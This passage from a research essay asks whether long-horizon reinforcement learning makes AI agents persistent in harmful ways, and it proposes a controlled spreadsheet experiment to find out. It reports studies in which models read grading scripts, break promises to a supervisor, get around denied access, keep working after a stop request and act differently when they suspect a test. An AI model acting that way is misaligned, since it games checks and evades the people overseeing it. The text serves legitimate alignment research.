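A test that the model passes in 60% of attempts has an error-incoherence of 0.6, and a test it never passes has an error-incoherence of 0. A model that can't fix a bug therefore counts as perfectly coherent, even though it isn't pursuing a wrong goal. An agent with one fixed goal could also look incoherent if it tried a different approach each time and only some worked.

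Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced models are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. However, their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe that training had not meaningfully rewarded the wrong objective. Where training does reward the wrong objective, they would expect consistent errors to dominate as models improve. OpenAI's incidents fit this second case better, because its graders had sometimes rewarded cheating.

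None of these studies varied the length of reinforcement learning episodes while holding the rest of the training fixed.

| Study | What got longer | Result | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | Transcripts the model imitated, from 4K to 16K tokens | More successes up to 12K, then level; some signs of over-persistence at 16K | What a reward would select, or the effect of length apart from extra training text |
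| Alparslan and colleagues | Amount of reinforcement learning on single responses | Instrumental rate fell from 38% to 12% | The effect of more actions per episode, or whether the response limit hid later plans |
| Everitt and colleagues | Nothing in training; they compared finished models | Most models didn't fully use their abilities | Why some models try harder than others |
| Arike and colleagues | Time spent on a temporary goal during testing | More drift after longer phases, probably from copying earlier behavior | Whether longer training makes a goal more stable |
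| Menon and colleagues | Inherited history during testing | Newer models resisted pressure, but several copied a weaker agent's drift | Which change in training made newer models steadier |
| Hägele and colleagues | Reasoning and actions during testing | Longer attempts had less consistent errors | Whether length caused the inconsistency, or whether a consistent error reflects a goal |

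## Separating the effect of horizon from everything that changes with it

Comparing a model trained on long tasks with one trained on short tasks does not isolate the effect of horizon on persistence, because real models that differ in training horizon also differ in much else. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describes developers training agents in about a million environments, and says that reinforcement learning now uses more computing than pretraining on balance. The developers of one model, Beam, pretrained it on about 6,100 processors for just under four weeks, then ran reinforcement learning on 10,500 processors for another four weeks and collected more than 100 million attempts. The move from single answers to long tasks therefore came with much more training on many more kinds of task, and comparing a 2024 model with a 2026 one measures the combined effect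 of these changes.

### What else changes

Extra training can change a model's behavior even if the tasks stay the same. OLMo-3-32B-Think and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think share all their training data, but the later model had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, remarks that it may be taking a test appear about twice as often in the later model's output. Such remarks are associated with better scores on safety tests, so a model trained on long-horizon tasks could look safer than it is if it also trained for more weeks.

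The examples a model imitates also affect its behavior. The same analysis found that these remarks became much more common during imitation, almost disappeared during training on preference pairs, and returned with reinforcement learning. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) found a similar pattern in a smaller OLMo model, whose safety-related values strengthened during imitation and weakened during preference training. Two models with the same training horizon can therefore behave differently because they imitated different examples. After imitating Claude's transcripts, and before any reinforcement learning, *KLong*'s agent was already working for almost nine hours.

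The variety and order of training tasks can also change what an agent pursues. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small agents to reach colored shapes in mazes, always with a limit of 200 steps. Agents trained on goals with a wider range of colors and shapes pursued more kinds of object in new mazes. Agents trained on one goal and then another still tended to head for objects that resembled the first. Language-model developers often train on short tasks before long ones, so a model trained on long tasks may keep habits from an earlier stage.

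Longer tasks are usually also harder. Golubev and colleagues switched to harder bugs when they doubled their turn limit. If their model then gave up less often, the cause could have been the extra turns or practice with bugs that a first attempt didn't fix. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by adding moves to a puzzle without changing its rules.

Long tasks also tend to come with more tools. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports that versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training looked for or read the grading script in up to a third of attempts on some tests. A model that can only write an answer cannot do this, so giving it access to files could raise the measured rate from zero to a third without any further training.

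The kind of reward often changes along with the horizon. A hidden test scored the DeepChem fix, while a language model graded the hours-long attempts in *KLong*. Confident comments in the code might raise the grade from a language model but can't make a failing test pass, so training with the two kinds of reward could produce different habits even over the same number of actions.

A more capable model can also seem more inclined to break rules because its attempts succeed more often. Suppose two models each try to get around a block in 20% of runs. If the first succeeds in half of its attempts and the second in a tenth, researchers who count only successes will record them in 10% of runs for the first model and 2% for the second.

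Prompts and reasoning effort also affect the results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* compares two training setups in which models learned to cheat, one using prompts and the other invented documents. The most extreme misconduct appeared with prompts, but some runs with documents had a higher overall rate of misconduct. In the Hugging Face incident, agents with larger reasoning-token budgets were more likely to join the message board. A fair comparison therefore has to give every model the same prompt and reasoning setting.

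### More actions give more chances

Even a model that doesn't change will misbehave in more of its runs if the runs get longer. If each action has an independent 0.1% chance of being misconduct, the share of runs with at least one case is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, where n is the number of actions. That is 1% of runs with 10 actions, 9.5% with 100, and 63% with 1,000.

Suppose researchers find misconduct in 10% of a short-trained model's runs, which last 100 actions, and in 30% of a long-trained model's runs, which last 300. The rate per run triples, but the rate per action only rises from about 0.11% to 0.12%, so nearly all the difference comes from the length of the runs.

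Dividing the number of misconduct cases by the number of actions doesn't fully solve the problem, because the cases may be concentrated in a few runs. At a rate of 0.1% per action, runs of a thousand actions average one case each. If cases were independent, about 63% of runs would contain at least one, but if they occurred in groups of ten, only 10% of runs would. Actions also differ in how much opportunity they give for misconduct. An agent that opens files all day may never encounter a rule it could break, while another has a request blocked every few minutes. A better measure is how often the agent misbehaves when it has a specific opportunity, such as just after the system denies a request.

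Agents stop when they solve their tasks, as in the Hugging Face incident, so the runs that reach action 900 include a disproportionate share of impossible tasks and failed approaches. Misconduct could become more common late in a run for this reason alone. Researchers can avoid this problem by having different models continue the same half-finished run and comparing what they do next.

A longer attempt also gives a model more chances to misbehave during training, so it is more likely to contain misconduct that an update could reinforce. But a hundred ten-action attempts contain as many actions as one thousand-action attempt and, on average, as many cases of misconduct. If researchers match the total number of actions in training, models trained on short and long attempts will get the same number of chances to discover a trick.

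### Amount and variety of training

Højmark and colleagues' main experiment shows how an effect of extra training could be mistaken for an effect of horizon. They studied reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model thinks about its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect from ordinary behavior because, whenever the grader rewards helpful work, a reward-seeking model acts the same as one whose goal is to help the user.

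The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which OpenAI's grader preferred single quotation marks in code and the company's leadership preferred double ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Both styles work equally well in Python, so if each copy uses whichever style it believes the grader prefers, its beliefs about the grader determine its choice. The researchers had to give the leadership the opposite preference because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

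The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party correctly. They then applied it to four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, covering three coding styles and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. Across 14 coding tests, later versions favored the grader more strongly, while the balance between the other parties changed much less.

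The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the job. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

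In both cases, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The gap grew from 16 percentage points early in the run to 78 points late in the run. A second test, about falsifying a report, gave a similar result.

Later versions might have learned the documents better, or reasoned for longer and so had more chance to recall them. The small change in the gap between users and leadership is some evidence against these explanations, but it isn't decisive, because a model that favored neither would show no gap however well it remembered the documents. Højmark and colleagues also checked these and other explanations separately and concluded that none accounted for the rise.

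The rise was among the clearest on short Python problems that the model answered in one response, so it didn't depend on a long test. It was smaller and less consistent on programming exercises where the model worked in an environment. Researchers who compared a briefly trained short-horizon model with a long-horizon model that had received many more updates could find the same rise and attribute it to horizon rather than to the extra training. The o3 experiment can't rule out some effect of length, though, because a model's responses may grow during a run, as R1-Zero's did.

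More reinforcement learning doesn't always produce this effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on versions of OLMo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and found no such increase. Alparslan and colleagues had also found that the rate of instrumental replies fell in an OLMo 3 model. The kind of reward may matter more than the amount of training. Højmark and colleagues tested a copy of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted one of its coding habits by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 in the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points in the cheating copy and 2 in the original.

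Variety might have an effect of its own. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common.

An equation in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) helps to explain how variety could be one of those pressures. Leaving out the noise, it has the form

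change in an attempt's probability = η × current probability × f

where η is the learning rate and f measures how strongly training favors the attempt. The value of f depends on how well other attempts did, including attempts at other problems, and on how much learning from each one affects this attempt. A habit that helps with many problems can therefore gain from all of them, while a trick that suits one problem gains mostly from that one.

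*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, applies this idea to reward-seeking and suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. The model divides attempts into those that reason about the grader and those that rely on a skill specific to the environment. In a single environment, reasoning about the grader takes over if it gets more reward from the start or improves faster with practice. Adding environments favors it further if it gets more reward on average and transfers between environments at least as well as the specific skills do. The rarer this reasoning is before training, the more environments are needed for it to take over.

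Suppose a developer can run 10,000 training attempts. If they all use one environment, the language model can use every attempt to practice a trick that works only in that environment. If they are spread across 100 environments, it can practice each such trick in only about 100 attempts, but it could still practice working out what the grader checks in all 10,000. This calculation does not include episode length. *Physics of RL* notes that the same reasoning could apply to other general habits, such as seeking power.

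The toy model assumes that improving one way of working never improves the other, which its author calls probably unrealistic. A commenter objected that it also ignores how hard each skill is to learn. The model's main prediction could still be right, and it is relevant to horizon because a long task often involves several kinds of work. An agent that spends 12 hours reproducing a paper has to read, write code, run experiments and interpret results. Replacing short tasks with tasks like this increases variety even if the number of tasks stays the same.

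Reward-seeking could also make a model look as if it had acquired long-term goals. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a classic reward-seeker aims for high reward on the current episode. A model that became a reward-seeker through extensive training only on short tasks might stop after ten actions in a short test but keep trying for hours in a long one.

### An experiment that varies horizon alone

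A decisive experiment would start every training run from the same base model, before any training on tasks with actions. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which small differences at the start of reinforcement learning can grow. Two models that start with slightly different habits might therefore behave very differently after identical training.

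The tasks could be workbooks with errors in 16 linked sheets. Each sheet takes about ten actions to repair, and its totals feed into the next. A program scores each sheet when the agent finishes it. One action in twenty fails at random, for example because a file is locked, and all copies have the same tools. The researchers would train three groups:

| Group | Length of an episode | Scores that affect an action |
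|---|---|---|
| Short episodes | One sheet, 10 actions | Its own sheet |
| Long episodes, short credit | Sixteen sheets, 160 actions | Its own sheet |
| Long episodes, long credit | Sixteen sheets, 160 actions | Its own sheet and all later ones |

Copies with short episodes start each episode with the earlier sheets already correct. The two groups with a short credit horizon receive the same kind of feedback, so a difference between them would come from what the agent encounters in a long attempt, such as its own earlier mistakes and a long history. The two groups with long episodes encounter the same kinds of situation at the start of training and differ only in credit horizon, as in *MONA*'s experiments. For example, writing a script on the first sheet that speeds up the other fifteen would earn extra reward only with a long credit horizon.

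The researchers would then test every copy on workbooks with 1, 4, 16 and 64 sheets. Varying the number of sheets in the test separately from the number in training would show how much misconduct comes from having more chances to misbehave. A second version could measure the effect of variety by adding twenty other kinds of task to half the copies' training while keeping the total number of tokens the same.

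A single comparison can't match the copies on both amount of training and skill. If all copies train on the same number of tokens, the short-episode copies will probably become better at single sheets, because they get cleaner feedback. If the researchers instead train every copy until it repairs 60% of new sheets correctly, the long-episode copies will probably have used more tokens. The researchers can solve this by saving each copy at many points during training and making both comparisons. A difference that appears in both is unlikely to be due to extra training or greater skill alone. Comparing the copies at several amounts of training is also safer than comparing them at one, because *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) shows that the ranking of reinforcement learning methods can change with the amount of data.

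Success rates alone would reveal little about persistence, so the tests should measure five kinds of behavior:

- **Recovery.** Each copy takes over the same half-finished attempt just after a command has failed, and the researchers count how many different remedies it tries. In some versions the obstacle is a fault, and in others it is a notice that the file's owner has denied access. Trying another route is useful in the first case and misconduct in the second.
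- **Stopping on request.** A message partway through asks the agent to stop, and the researchers count its actions after that. The request comes early in some runs and almost at the end in others.
- **Giving up.** Some workbooks refer to a source file that doesn't exist. The right response is to report this, but similar workbooks have a file that is merely hard to find, so an agent that always gives up would also score badly.
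- **Needless acquisition.** The agent can request more tool calls. Requests count as needless only when it already has plenty for the work that remains.
- **Transfer.** The researchers repeat the other four measurements on unrelated work, such as planning a trip or fixing a program, where tricks for repairing spreadsheets are no help.

Training should either leave out the stop requests, denied files and missing sources or include them equally often for every group. Otherwise, one group could do better simply because it had practiced the test.

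### How many tests and how many training runs

Suppose 10% of short-trained agents ignore a request to stop and the researchers want to detect a rise to 15%. They need about 690 independent trials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With 100 trials per group, they would miss it more often than not.

Testing one trained copy 690 times measures that copy precisely, but another copy trained the same way might behave differently. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained the same small model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order. Some copies came to claim humanlike feelings, one wrote like a party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. The model chose its own rewards, so the results probably varied more than usual, but two copies trained with different horizons clearly could differ by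 chance.

If the true rate differs between training runs of the same kind by a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, detecting a five-point effect takes about 17 runs per group, even with unlimited testing of each copy. If the standard deviation is only 2 points, about four runs per group are enough. A pilot with a few runs per group would show which figure is closer. Three groups of 17 would take 51 runs, which is feasible for a small model but not for a leading commercial one. A small model may also fail to carry habits over to unrelated tasks when a larger one would, so if the small model shows no transfer, the experiment would need to be repeated with at least one larger model.

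### What each position predicts

If Soares is right that long tasks full of surprises select for general persistence, the copies trained on long episodes should recover more often, and the difference should remain when the groups are equally skilled and when the work is unrelated to spreadsheets. The results would support his warning about shutdown only if those copies also got around denied access, or kept working after a request to stop, more often than the others.

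Christiano's view is that such tendencies grow with general competence. If he is right, groups trained on the same number of tokens should differ in this behavior when one has become more capable, but they should differ little or not at all once their success rates match. Copies saved later in training should show more of the behavior in all three groups.

The results would support limiting the credit horizon if the two groups with short credit behaved alike while the group with long credit prepared more for later sheets, including by requesting calls it didn't need. Developers could then keep long episodes and change how the update assigns credit. If both groups with long episodes differed from the group with short episodes, shortening the credit horizon would not be enough.

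If the misconduct comes from having more opportunities, all the groups will misbehave at about the same rate per opportunity, and longer tests will contain more cases. If it comes from the variety of training tasks, copies trained on twenty extra kinds of task will show more general reward-seeking at every episode length, as *Physics of RL* predicts.

The five measurements might also not change together. Copies trained on long episodes might recover from faults more often and still stop when asked, which would mean that training can produce useful persistence without making an agent harder to interrupt. Or they might keep searching for files that don't exist without seeking extra tool calls, which would suggest over-persistence rather than a drive to acquire resources.
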